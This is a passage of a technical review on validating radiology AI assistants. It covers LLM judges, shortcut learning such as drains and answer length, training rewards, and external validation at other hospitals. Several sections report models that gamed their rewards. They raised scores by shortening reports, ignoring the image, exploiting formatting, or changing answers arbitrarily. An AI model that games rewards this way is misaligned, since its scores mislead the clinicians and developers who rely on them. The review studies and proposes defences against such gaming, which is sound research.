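Counting words did almost as well as GREEN on ReXVal, which many developers have used to validate their judges, presumably because longer drafts contain more errors. Wang and Li (2026) found in *HalluCXR* that the length of a model's answer alone predicted, with an AUC of 0.78, whether the answer contained an error. Length fits the definition of a shortcut, and a judge that had learned only to mark down long drafts would look competent on ReXVal.

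For the body CT benchmark, the researchers matched the style and length of each patient's three drafts. This made word count useless, and GREEN's τ fell to 0.16. GREEN's scores may have depended on length, but GREEN was built for chest X-rays, so the change in report type could also explain the drop.

RadMatch's elaborate procedure agreed with radiologists no better overall than a single request to the same model. Its advantage is that a person can check each decision. When three radiologists reviewed its decisions on 60 studies, they confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but agreed that an error was significant in only 75 of 100 cases. They saw RadMatch's decisions before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

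Newer judges don't always do better. Bologna and colleagues tested several on 444 pairs of reports covering nine types of scan. When GPT-4.1 mini scored the pairs, τ was 0.42 with GREEN's instructions, 0.22 with CRIMSON's and 0.45 with VERT's. They also fine-tuned an open model on similar pairs, which raised its τ to 0.58. On chest X-ray reports from another benchmark, the fine-tuned model reached only 0.19. The two benchmarks use different kinds of score, so the drop may not be due to a shortcut, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a judge tuned on one set of reports will work on the hospital's own reports.

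In a review of 134 healthcare studies, Li and colleagues found that judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of verdicts, with a median of 83%. Correlations between judges' and experts' scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94. Each range comes from only 13 of the studies. Agreement also depends on which expert verdict is used as the reference. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

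None of this agreement rules out the drain shortcut. For ReXVal and the body CT benchmark, the radiologists also compared each draft with a reference, so a judge that matched them perfectly would still give the assistant full marks for a pneumothorax it had inferred from a drain.

### When one answer dominates

Percentage agreement can be high just because nearly every case has the same answer. Cohen's κ corrects for this. It is 0 when two raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Li and colleagues cite a study with 80% agreement but a κ of 0.59. Across the ten studies that reported κ, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.88.

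The judge in *HalluCXR*, a Gemini model, read each chest X-ray's labels and reference report and looked for errors in another model's answer. Two of the paper's co-authors, both trained in clinical informatics, annotated 250 answers, and the judge also gave verdicts on 210 of these.

| 210 answers | People found an error | People found no error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reported an error | 171 | 34 |
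| Judge reported no error | 1 | 4 |

Wang and Li report an F1 score of 0.907 for the judge. F1 combines the share of error reports that were right with the share of real errors caught, and a program that always reported an error would score 0.901. The judge's κ was 0.15, which Wang and Li attribute to the shortage of error-free answers. That shortage does lower κ, but the judge also wrongly flagged 34 of the 38 answers in which people found no error, so it would be of little use for deciding which drafts are safe to sign.

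A second judge, GPT-5.1, agreed with the first on 97.4% of 2,158 answers. The first judge's agreement with people was only 83%, though on a different sample. Two judges that report an error almost every time will agree whether or not they are right, so a second judge can't replace a clinician's review.

Average agreement can also hide differences between easy and hard questions. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to mark short answers about CT and MRI scans. The model was told to accept answers similar in meaning to the stored ones. Two reviewers, who didn't know the judge's verdicts, checked 380 answers. The judge matched human evaluation in 90.6% of cases, with a κ of 0.72. But agreement was about 94% on questions about the body part shown, and only 77% to 81% on questions about disease.

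### Sampling for rare findings

Only 21 of the 856 X-rays in *HalluCXR* had a pneumothorax label. If a judge accepted every report that missed a pneumothorax, its overall agreement with radiologists would fall by at most 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 210 reports would include about five for X-rays with that label, too few to reveal the problem.

Rare kinds of error are also easy to overlook. In the chest X-ray reports that Bologna and colleagues studied, τ was between 0.52 and 0.59 for the two most common kinds, false findings and omissions, and between 0.26 and 0.47 for rarer ones, such as wrong locations or severities.

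The remedy is to sample each important finding separately. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 drafts with references, and a radiologist checks 300 of the judge's verdicts on pneumothorax, 100 from each of three groups.

| Invented figures | Drafts | Checked | Judge agrees with radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference reports a pneumothorax | 250 | 100 | 70% |
| Only the draft reports one | 150 | 100 | 60% |
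| Neither reports one | 9,600 | 100 | 97% |

Weighting each group by its size gives an overall agreement of 95.8%, but the judge is wrong for 30% of the patients whose reference reports a pneumothorax. With 100 patients in that group, the margin of error on the 30% is nine percentage points either way. A random sample of 300 would have included only seven or eight of those patients.

The team should choose the first group so that half of its X-rays show no drain, and weight those results in the same way if it wants an overall figure. The radiologist should look at the X-ray before reading the reference. Otherwise, the check will repeat any mistakes in the reference, such as the missed nodule in the earlier example.

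If there are too few real cases of a rare finding, the team can plant errors in correct reports. Bologna and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to add one to three false findings to a report or remove one to three real ones. The judges caught most of the false findings but undercounted the omissions whenever a report had more than one. The team should therefore include some reports with several findings removed.

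A radiologist has to review the planted errors too. An expert who read 100 of the altered reports found six implausible. For the body CT benchmark, Corbière and colleagues asked a language model to plant only clinically significant errors, but radiologists logged the invented findings and rated 71% of them insignificant. Two radiologists should grade each error, because they may disagree about which ones are significant. On that benchmark, agreement between radiologists (τ) was 0.69 for the total number of errors but only 0.40 for the number of significant ones.

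## Checking what the training reward teaches

Judges and stored answers also supply training rewards, so a fault in either can become a fault in the assistant. If a model can get most of the reward without using the image, training does little to teach it to use the image. A developer can estimate before training starts how much of the reward a model can get without the image, and a hospital can ask a vendor for that estimate.

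### What a model earns without looking

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on yes-or-no questions about X-rays, and the correct answer to 53.6% of them is "no". The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model that always answers "no" earns 0.536 on average. If a model ignores the image and answers "yes" to a random share *p* of the questions, it earns

$$0.464\,p + 0.536\,(1-p) = 0.536 - 0.072\,p.$$

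This rises as *p* falls, so training pushes the model towards answering "no" every time. Using the image eventually increases the reward more, but at first it helps very little. A model early in training might be right about 50% of the X-rays with the finding and 57% of those without it. Its average reward would be 0.464 × 0.50 + 0.536 × 0.57 = 0.538, barely above the 0.536 for always answering "no". Once a model gives the same answer every time, every advantage is zero and the reward can no longer correct it.

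Matched pairs remove this incentive, because each question comes with one X-ray that shows the finding and one that doesn't. Always answering "no", always answering "yes" and tossing a coin all earn an average reward of 0.5, and all have a score *Y* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0. On matched pairs, *Y* is 1 less than twice the average reward, so a model can average more than 0.5 only by telling the two images apart.

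| Invented model | Reward, ordinary questions | Reward, matched pairs | *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0.536 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Always answers "yes" | 0.464 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Has begun to read the image | 0.538 | 0.535 | 0.07 |
| Follows the drain at hospital A | 0.895 | 0.889 | 0.78 |

Clues in the wording, such as a correct option that is usually the longest, also stop raising the reward, because both X-rays come with the same text. But matching pairs only on findings doesn't remove the chest drain shortcut in the last row, because one X-ray can still show a drain when the other doesn't. If the developer also matches on drains, so that both X-rays show one or neither does, the model that follows the drain gives the same answer twice and earns 0.5.

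### Reward models that hardly need the image

A learned reward model can pick up text clues from its training data. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested this with three collections of preferred and rejected answers about everyday images. They trained a reward model on each collection and tested it on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4% on new pairs from the same collection and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. Guessing would give 50%.

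The images contributed very little to the 91.4% accuracy. Removing them from both training and testing lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and removing them only from testing lowered it by 2.8 points.

In POVID, a collection of paired preferred and rejected answers, the rejected answers are correct answers with false details added. A reward model trained on POVID ranked every new POVID pair correctly, but its accuracy was as low as 47.8% on other data. It had apparently learned to score answers lower for extra descriptive detail, whatever the picture showed. Length was only part of the problem, because balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers lowered text-only accuracy only slightly.

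Their remedy is to train a second reward model on the text alone, alongside the main one, and to give more weight to the pairs it gets wrong. If *L* is the main model's penalty on a pair and *L*<sub>text</sub> is the text-only model's, the weight is

$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L + L_{\text{text}}}.$$

Suppose the main model gives the preferred answer a probability of 60% in two pairs, for a penalty of 0.51 each. In the first pair, the text-only model gives that answer a probability of 90%, so its penalty is 0.11 and the pair's weight is 0.17. In the second, it gives 20%, so its penalty is 1.61 and the weight is 0.76. The second pair, where the text alone doesn't identify the preferred answer, counts more than four times as much. The developer discards the text-only model after training.

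Reweighting raised average accuracy on the other collections from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on the same collection from 91.4% to 90.2%. It also helped when a reward model had to pick the best of 64 answers. On one benchmark, MM-Vet, the assistant scored 43.4 with no selection, 39.9 when an ordinary reward model trained on the RLHF-V collection picked the answers, and 44.5 when the reweighted version did. GPT-4o graded these answers, so the scores reflect any faults it has as a judge.

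Li and colleagues did not use medical data. Their text-only model can't detect a chest drain in an image, so it gives no extra weight to cases where a drain misleads the main model.

The medical reward model in *MedGR2* (Zhi, Guo and Li, 2026) may have a similar weakness. It was trained on four grades of text: radiologists' original reports scored 10, copies with some words replaced by synonyms scored 6, copies with phrases deleted at random scored 0, and irrelevant or invented responses scored −6. A model could separate the first three grades by wording alone, without learning to check a report against an image.

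The weighting of the training reward makes any shortcut in the reward model more serious. The training reward is 0.8 times the learned score, plus 0.2 if the answer is correct. Unless the developers rescaled the learned score, it can move the reward by 12.8 points, while a correct answer adds only 0.2. Reinforcement learning raised the assistant's accuracy from 85.6% to 87.5%, but that gain doesn't show whether the reward model uses the image. A developer can check this by scoring the same answers again with the images swapped.

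### Higher accuracy with less use of the image

The clearest medical evidence comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026), which compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that reads images. The first was the starting model. Other researchers had trained the second with a verifiable reward on about 23,000 text-only medical questions, and the third on image questions from PMC-VQA. Each version answered 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks, first with the right image and then with a grey rectangle or an altered image. A later paper, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), added a run with no image.

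| 400 questions | Starting model | Trained on text questions | Trained on image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, right image | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy, altered image | 43.8% | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| Accuracy, grey rectangle | 43.5% | 44.8% | 46.3% |
| Accuracy, no image | 34.5% | 47.0% | 54.8% |
| Image sensitivity | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |

Training on image questions raised accuracy by 2.3 points but lowered image sensitivity by 8.4 points. The trained model did almost as well with no image as with the right one. Its accuracy without an image rose from 34.5% to 54.8%, but part of that rise may only reflect a greater willingness to answer when no image is attached, because accuracy rose much less when the model was given a grey rectangle.

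The samples are small, and the gain in accuracy is compatible with no change. The 8.4-point fall in image sensitivity has a margin of error of about seven points if we treat the two figures as independent. Results on a single benchmark are less certain still, because each has only 100 questions. On PathVQA, for example, the model trained on text scored nine points higher with the altered image than with the right one, but the interval runs from 21 points higher to five points lower.

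It is also unclear what the altered images were. *Beyond Accuracy* describes them as images taken from other questions, but the later paper gives the same figures for the original image cut into squares and rearranged.

The results on PMC-VQA, the benchmark that supplied the image questions for training, are the most consistent with a text shortcut. Accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the right image and from 25% to 44% with the altered one, so the advantage of having the right image fell from 25 points to 13. The model had learned to answer many more of these questions without using the image's content.

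On VQA-RAD, by contrast, the advantage of the right image grew from nine points to 17, even though image sensitivity fell from 43% to 29%. The model changed fewer answers, and the changes it still made were more often justified. A fall in image sensitivity can therefore mean that a model has become less erratic, so a team should measure it alongside accuracy on swapped images.

The models' written reasoning did little to reveal when an answer didn't depend on the image. The model trained on image questions described something visible in 70% of its responses, and in 61% of those, its answer stayed the same with the altered image. In one example, a model trained on text questions was asked whether the liver in a CT scan was normal, but received a chest X-ray. It noted that a chest X-ray shows little of the liver, then concluded that the liver appeared normal.

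The same doubt applies to much larger gains. In *CARE-X*, Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026) trained a chest X-ray model with rewards that included 1 point for each correct answer. Its accuracy rose from 90.8% to 94.0% on ReXVQA, the benchmark on which a text-only guesser outscored radiologists. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the model reads X-rays better.

### Report scores as rewards

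When developers train a model to draft radiology reports, they often reward it with a score computed automatically by comparing each draft with the radiologist's report. The model then learns the easiest way to raise that score.

When RadGraph-F1 is the reward, a model that is often wrong can score higher by leaving findings out. If the reference contains ten clinical terms, a draft with four terms, all correct, scores 0.57, while a draft with ten terms, five of them correct, scores 0.50.

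Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same chest X-ray model, RadVLM, with four different rewards. BERTScore and GLEU measure how similar a report's wording is to the reference. RadCliQ combines RadGraph, CheXbert and measures of wording, and was designed to agree better with radiologists.

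| Reward used in training | RadGraph | CheXbert | GREEN, never a reward | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 characters |
| RadGraph | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 characters |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 206 characters |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 209 characters |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 characters |

With RadGraph as the reward, reports shrank by more than half and the CheXbert score fell by almost a third. Even the RadGraph score rose less than it did with the other rewards, though this comparison isn't quite fair because the reward used a stricter version of RadGraph than the score in the table.

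Another wording score, BLEU-4, counts shared sequences of up to four words. In *REVA-PO*, Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) chose it as their reward because it varied little and tended to move in the same direction as clinical scores. Their model had higher clinical scores than earlier methods, but rewarding shared wording may also encourage stock phrases.

The better results with RadCliQ have limits. GREEN, like the reward, depends on the reference report, so it shares some of the reward's weaknesses. The improvement was also smaller for rare findings. The average CheXbert score across its 14 labels, which gives rare findings the same weight as common ones, rose only from 30.5 to 33.4, while another model, LLaVA-Rad, scored 39.2.

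### One trained model, three checkers

A judge can also supply the training reward, in which case a higher score may mean that the model is better or only that it suits the judge. Vosoughi and colleagues examined this with matched pairs of chest X-rays. They trained the model Qwen3-VL-8B to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray. A separate text-only judge then read the checklist and one sentence from a radiology report, and decided whether the checklist supported the sentence. The reward was 1 if the judge's verdict matched the label derived from the report and 0 otherwise.

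The sentence was never in the model's input, so the model couldn't tailor the checklist to it. Using the same checklist for every patient would earn half the reward and give a *Y* of 0.

The researchers ran the training three times, then ran three checkers on the saved checklists: the judge that had supplied the reward, MedGemma, and a simple rule that compares the checklist's "present" or "absent" with the sentence. MedGemma and the rule had played no part in training. The table gives results for 273 pairs from new patients, averaged over the three runs. A false alarm is the rejection of a sentence that agrees with the label.

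| Checker | *Y* before training | Change in *Y* (95% interval) | False alarms before | Change in false alarms (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 3.3 | +12.6 (6.9 to 18.2) | 40.7% | −2.7 points (+1.9) |
| MedGemma | 2.2 | +11.8 (5.2 to 18.6) | 35.9% | +3.4 points (+8.8) |
| Judge used in training | 4.0 | +6.6 (2.3 to 11.0) | 49.1% | +6.8 points (+11.2) |

The model's scores also rose clearly on two checkers it had not trained against, so it had learned more than how to score well with one judge. A shuffling test supports this conclusion. The researchers shuffled the checklists among X-rays in the same group, and in every run the real arrangement scored higher than all 200 shuffles.

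The gain came with a risk of more false alarms. The researchers had decided in advance that the upper bound on the increase in false alarms should not exceed five points for either outside checker. Only the simple rule met this limit, so they call the outcome a trade-off rather than a success.

### When silence counts as "absent"

Surprisingly, the judge that supplied the reward measured the smallest gain. Much of this is due to how it treated findings that the checklist left out. During training, software put the findings in a fixed order and marked every unmentioned one as absent. For the results in the table, the checkers instead read the checklists as the model wrote them. After training, the three versions of the model listed an average of 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 of the 12 findings.

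When the judge was given the new patients' checklists in the training format, its measured gain rose from 6.4 to 11.2 points and its increase in false alarms fell from 7.2 to 2.0. On the pairs used during development, MedGemma's measured gain instead fell from 7.0 to 3.1. The difference between the two checkers' changes on those pairs was statistically clear, although neither change was clear on its own.

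Vosoughi and colleagues then gave the checklists to six more judges. The eight judges accepted between 1% and 97% of correct negative sentences, such as "no pleural effusion", about findings that the checklist didn't mention. Marking the missing findings as absent led seven of the judges to accept at least 97% of these sentences, but also 90% to 98% of the incorrect ones, such as "no pneumothorax" when a pneumothorax was labelled as present.

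In a follow-up, the researchers reduced the reward in proportion to the number of findings the model left out. The model then listed all 12 findings every time, but *Y* did not detectably improve.

The model also learned some findings much better than others. A group of checklists could change the model only if their rewards differed. This happened in 42% to 48% of groups for sentences about fluid in or around the lungs, but in only 2% to 4% for pneumothorax, lung lesions and fractures. The model almost never marked the rarest findings, and by the end of two of the three runs it marked an enlarged heart on every X-ray.

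An early version of the reward gave 0 to any checklist with invalid formatting, and the model learned to write valid checklists while its findings barely changed. The researchers fixed this by having software repair each checklist's formatting before the judge read it.

A developer can test a reward before training by using it to score perfect outputs. Vosoughi and colleagues wrote checklists directly from the labels. The simple rule gave these checklists a *Y* of 100, but the judge used in training gave them only 68.5 and MedGemma 53.4. A judge that misreads perfect checklists this often will also penalise some correct ones during training.

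The evidence for this approach is limited so far. A different starting model, trained once in the same way, showed no detectable gain and ended up listing only one finding. When the researchers trained the original model directly on the labels in a single run, *Y* rose by 15.1 points on the development pairs, compared with 9.7 for the reinforcement-learning run. Labels for all 12 findings give the model more information than a verdict on one sentence, so a developer who has those labels should probably train on them directly.

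### Reweighting by changing the answer's surface

Liu and colleagues also reweight a reward model's training pairs, but they base the weights on how sensitive the scores are to style. They edit the preferred answer's formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping its content, and measure how much the gap between the two answers' scores changes. They give less weight to pairs whose gap changes a lot.

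Reweighting raised a small reward model's accuracy on the hardest part of a text benchmark from 41.3% to 50.0%, and a larger one's from 49.8% to 54.4%. The weights have to be updated as the model learns. When the researchers computed them only once, before training, the small model's accuracy fell to 38.5%, below its score without reweighting.

The method is untested on images, but a developer could adapt it by editing a cue in the X-ray, such as a visible drain, instead of the style of the answer. A pair whose preference depends on the drain would then get less weight.

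### Paying for answers that follow the image

A more direct remedy is to add a bonus when the answer changes with the image. In their later paper, Zafar and colleagues trained a model called CORAL with the reward

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] + 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{answer changes after the swap}].$$

Each symbol **1** equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The replacement was the most similar image with a different stored answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.3%, and the interval on the gain was 0.75 to 12.5 points. But the share of answers that stayed the same with the altered image also rose, from 51.8% to 69.8%. By this measure, answers depended less on the image, although the bonus was meant to make them depend on it more.

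The gain in accuracy may have other causes. Three of the four test benchmarks also supplied training questions, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same questions without the bonus.

The design of the bonus may explain part of the failure. As the paper describes it, the search for replacement images required a different stored answer but not the same question, so swapping the image didn't necessarily change the correct answer to the original question. Some pairs had a similarity of 1.00 and may even have been the same picture.

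The bonus also rewards any change of answer, whether or not the new answer is correct. A model that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time and changes its answer 75% of the time, so its average reward is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. A model that gets half the questions right from the text and never changes its answer averages only 0.5. Matched pairs avoid this problem because they reward the correct answer to each image, and random guessing scores no higher than a fixed answer.

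Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, found a similar problem in models that take both sound and images. When asked which instrument was playing, a model could name the one in the picture rather than the one in the recording. On questions about sound, the image influenced the answer about as much as the sound did. Rewarding models for using the right input didn't remove the shortcut, and some rewards from a judge strengthened it.

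Changing the training examples worked better. The researchers took two clips with different answers, combined each picture with each sound, and labelled all four combinations by the sound, so the picture no longer predicted the answer. They then trained the model directly on the correct answers, without a reward. The picture's share of the influence fell by 59.9%, and when picture and sound disagreed, the answer followed the sound 13.7 points more often.

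This method could suit an assistant that copies an old report. A developer would combine two patients' X-rays with each other's reports and label every combination according to what the X-ray shows. None of the studies described here tested the method on medical data.

Other designs reward a model for recognising when it lacks evidence or for looking in the right place. *DeFacto* (2025), which uses general images, rewards the answer "Unknown" when an image has been altered so that it no longer supports an answer, and penalises "Unknown" when the image does support one. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment* (2026), which uses medical images, rewards a model's choice of what to look at according to how well that content supports the answer and guides the model's next steps.

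### Composite rewards and evaluators kept out of training

Combining several report scores makes it harder to raise the reward by exploiting one of them. *Clinically Structured Surrogate Rewards for Post-SFT Medical Image Captioning* (2026) combines four components and matches each term in the reference with at most one term in the caption, so repeating a correct term adds nothing to the reward. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) also uses a four-component reward and gives more weight to rare findings. Both rewards still depend on reference text, which may be incomplete or wrong.

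A developer needs to check a composite reward with an evaluator that was never part of it. Ranjit and colleagues trained their model with a reward that combined BERTScore, RadGraph and GREEN, and kept CRIMSON out of training. Their model had the highest CRIMSON score on all four benchmarks, for example 0.236 on MIMIC-CXR against 0.170 for the next best model.

They describe their model's CRIMSON scores as strong evidence that the training improved quality. But they didn't run CRIMSON on the model before reinforcement learning, so the scores compare the trained model with other models and can't show what the reward changed. Most of the other metrics that weren't part of the reward did rise after training, but one, SEmb, fell from 0.448 to 0.418 on the CheXpert Plus benchmark.

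| Remedy | Tested on medical images? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Yes, with gains on new patients | A cue differs within the pairs, or a label is wrong |
| Reweighting with a text-only reward model | No | The cue is in the image |
| Reweighting by editing the answer's style | No | The edits miss the cue |
| Bonus for a changed answer | Yes, but answers changed less often | The bonus pays for arbitrary changes |
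| Swapped inputs labelled by the right one | No, only on sound and images | The cue is in the right input |
| Composite report reward | Yes, with better report scores | The reference report is incomplete or wrong |
| Evaluator kept out of training | Yes | The evaluator shares a weakness with the reward |

Matched pairs are the best-supported way to teach a model to use the image, though the evidence comes from a single study that used one starting model. A developer can combine the pairs with an outside evaluator at little extra cost.

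### Signs to watch during a training run

The developer should save outputs at regular intervals and test them on patients kept out of training. In the checklist study, a training run took 13 to 17 hours of graphics-processor time, while re-reading the saved checklists with another judge took minutes. These are the main warning signs:

- Accuracy without the images rises as fast as accuracy with them. The model is probably learning from the text.
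- The reward rises, but *Y* on matched pairs stays near zero for some findings. The developer should calculate *Y* for each finding, since an average can hide a pneumothorax that the model never learned to see.
- The reward rises while an outside score falls. The reward is probably paying for something other than quality.
- Reports suddenly become much shorter, as they did when RadGraph was the reward, or much longer.
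- The model reports a finding in nearly every patient or in none. The developer should compare these rates with the labels.
- More groups have tied rewards. The model may have mastered those cases or may be giving the same wrong answer every time, so someone has to look at whether the ties are at the top or the bottom.
- Most of the gain comes from valid formatting. Scoring repaired outputs shows how much is left.
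- False alarms rise along with *Y*. A judge that rejects more of everything can still look better overall.

*ConRub-Med* (2026) shows several of these signs in a model that answered medical questions without images. A judge scored each answer against a list of criteria. When the judge could only give or withhold credit, the training reward reached 0.780 to 0.802. When it could also subtract credit for incorrect content, the reward was lower, at 0.751 to 0.753, but the average score on medical benchmarks was higher (51.51 against 49.26) and the answers were shorter. The two rewards use different scales, so the gap between them means little by itself, but the benchmark scores and answer lengths suggest that the simpler reward encouraged the model to add material whether or not it was correct.

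The share of groups with exactly tied rewards also rose in that study, from 2.8% in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third. By then, 85% of the ties were at the maximum reward, so the reward could not distinguish good answers from better ones in those groups.

If warning signs appear, the developer can return to an earlier saved version and change the reward. Guo and colleagues build a similar step into training by returning at fixed intervals to the version with the best validation score. That score combines measures of wording with RadGraph, so it could miss faults that raise those measures. An evaluator used to choose between versions is no longer independent of the result, so the final test needs different patients and, if possible, a different evaluator.

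## Validating the assistant and its judge at other hospitals

An assistant that passes every test at one hospital may still rely on patterns specific to that hospital's scanners, patients and habits of care. External validation, or testing on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, can reveal this. Developers also use "validation" to mean tuning a model on spare data from the training hospitals, so a buyer should ask which kind a vendor means. The judge needs its own test at each hospital because the local reporting style can change its scores.

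### Designing the test

The developer should hold out whole hospitals for testing, not individual patients. If the developer splits the data by patient, each hospital's markers and machines appear in both the training and the test images, so a shortcut works equally well on both. A developer with data from five hospitals can train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each hospital has been the test set once. Hospitals that share an image archive or a reporting template should count as one.

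A hospital that buys a finished assistant cannot control the split. Its own X-rays are probably external, but it should ask the vendor which hospitals and public collections supplied the training data.

The test hospitals should differ in ways that might make a shortcut fail, such as the make of scanner, the care setting and how common the disease is. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) suggest listing the conditions that matter for each task. Their example for an assistant that drafts MRI reports includes images from the four leading scanner makers, variations in contrast and resolution, common imaging artefacts and pictures that aren't MRI scans.

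A team can vary the care setting within one organisation. For *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms*, researchers in Glasgow collected 1,000 consecutive chest X-rays from each of the health board's three sectors, all of outpatients or patients referred by family doctors. They drew another 1,000 from outpatients and inpatients in an earlier period. They call this sample external, but it came from the same health board, so it tests a change of setting and period rather than of organisation.

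The share of an assistant's alarms that are correct depends on the prevalence of the disease. Suppose an assistant detects 90% of pneumothoraces (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the other patients (its specificity). Among 1,000 emergency patients, 100 of whom have a pneumothorax, it raises 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones. Among 1,000 outpatients, 10 of whom have one, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. The share of correct alarms falls from 67% to 15%, although sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups. The team should therefore report all three measures for each hospital.

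The team should lock every threshold before it sees the results. An assistant that answers "yes" or "no" has no visible threshold, but changing its prompt can have the same effect as moving one. The team should therefore also lock the prompt, the model version and the software that turns free text into findings. If it adjusts any of these on the new hospital's cases, it needs fresh cases for the final test.

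Results also need breaking down by hospital and patient group, because an average can hide a failure. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the worst case. If overall sensitivity is *S* and a group makes up a share *x* of the patients, the group's sensitivity could be as low as

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1-S}{x}.$$

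A product's average sensitivity can be much higher than its sensitivity in one group of patients. One commercial chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, tested on groups in which 47% of the patients were women. Of every 100 patients with the disease, the product misses 16. If 47 of the 100 are women and all 16 misses are among them, sensitivity in women is 31 out of 47, or 66%. The same arithmetic applies to hospitals. If one hospital supplies 14% of the patients with the disease, the product could miss every case there and still have an overall sensitivity of 84%.

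Measuring each group separately takes many patients. Walston and colleagues estimate that a study of tuberculosis software needs about 139 infected patients of each sex to measure a sensitivity near 90% to within five percentage points. If 10% of patients have tuberculosis, the study needs about 2,800 patients in total. Of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined, 14 may have been too small.

### When two hospitals share a shortcut

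In their COVID-19 study, DeGrave and colleagues argued that a drop in accuracy at a new hospital can expose a shortcut, but a stable score doesn't rule one out. Some of their networks lost half of their performance on Spanish X-rays. They trained others on the Spanish data, where positive and negative images came from the same region, and these also did well on their own test images but poorly elsewhere. The data still contained shortcuts, even though its sources were better matched.

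Some of the accuracy the networks kept at the new hospital may also have come from shortcuts. Networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and in both, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images. A network that relied on such cues would keep some of its accuracy at the new hospital without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible but not certain, because they didn't measure how much of the remaining accuracy depended on the shared cues.

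Models that combine images and text also retain information about where an image came from. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, could predict the source of chest X-rays from a model's embeddings. Their source labels came from how the dataset was organised, not from confirmed hospital names, and the result doesn't show that a model uses the source information. The method that removed most of this information also reduced the model's usefulness the most.

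Suppose a hospital C, like hospital A, takes most of its X-rays on the wards after treatment has begun. The assistant that reports a pneumothorax whenever an X-ray shows a drain would do very well there.

| Invented hospital C | X-rays | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with a drain | 60 | 60 |
| Pneumothorax without a drain | 20 | 0 |
| Drain without a pneumothorax | 18 | 0 |
| Neither | 902 | 902 |
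| All | 1,000 | 962 (96.2%) |

This external result is slightly better than the 96.0% at hospital A, yet the assistant is wrong on every X-ray that shows a drain without the disease or the disease without a drain. The team should therefore report accuracy separately for each group in which the suspected cue points to the wrong answer. These groups contain only 20 and 18 X-rays, so the team would have to search several years of the archive for more.

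The team should also repeat the image swaps at each hospital, using pairs of X-rays matched on the suspected cue. At hospital C, ordinary swaps would give the assistant a swap specificity premium of 75 + 98 − 100 = 73, which looks excellent, but swaps within pairs matched on drains would give 0.

### How far performance falls

External validation used to be rare. AuntMinnie's *Most radiology AI studies lack proper validation* describes an early review by a South Korean team, which found that only 6% of radiology AI studies had tested on external data. A later review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found that 31% of studies had done so, and about a third of those used public datasets for the test.

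The same review could compare internal and external results in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, with changes ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% reduction. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) found a similar pattern in 86 algorithms.

| Change on external data, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Any decrease | 70 of 86 (81%) |
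| Decrease of at least 0.05 | 42 of 86 (49%) |
| Decrease of at least 0.10 | 21 of 86 (24%) |

Yu, Mohajer and Eng found no study feature associated with the size of the fall in performance, so a hospital can't use a study's design to predict how well an algorithm will do on its own patients. The true falls may be larger, since developers have less reason to publish a bad external result. Both reviews cover older algorithms, most of which did a single task.

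External tests are also uncommon for newer general-purpose models. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Only 9.8% had reported tests on data from external sites, and 31.4% had no robustness test of any kind. For a third of the models, the evidence of robustness was consistent results across several datasets, which is weaker evidence because the relationship between those datasets is usually unknown.

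### The evidence behind products on the market

Products authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often have little public evidence of how they perform at other hospitals. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined 903 AI-enabled devices, three quarters of them for radiology. The public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%) and stated that there was none for 218 (24.1%). Of the 505 studies, 193 were known to be retrospective, 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised trials. The documents didn't give the design of the rest.

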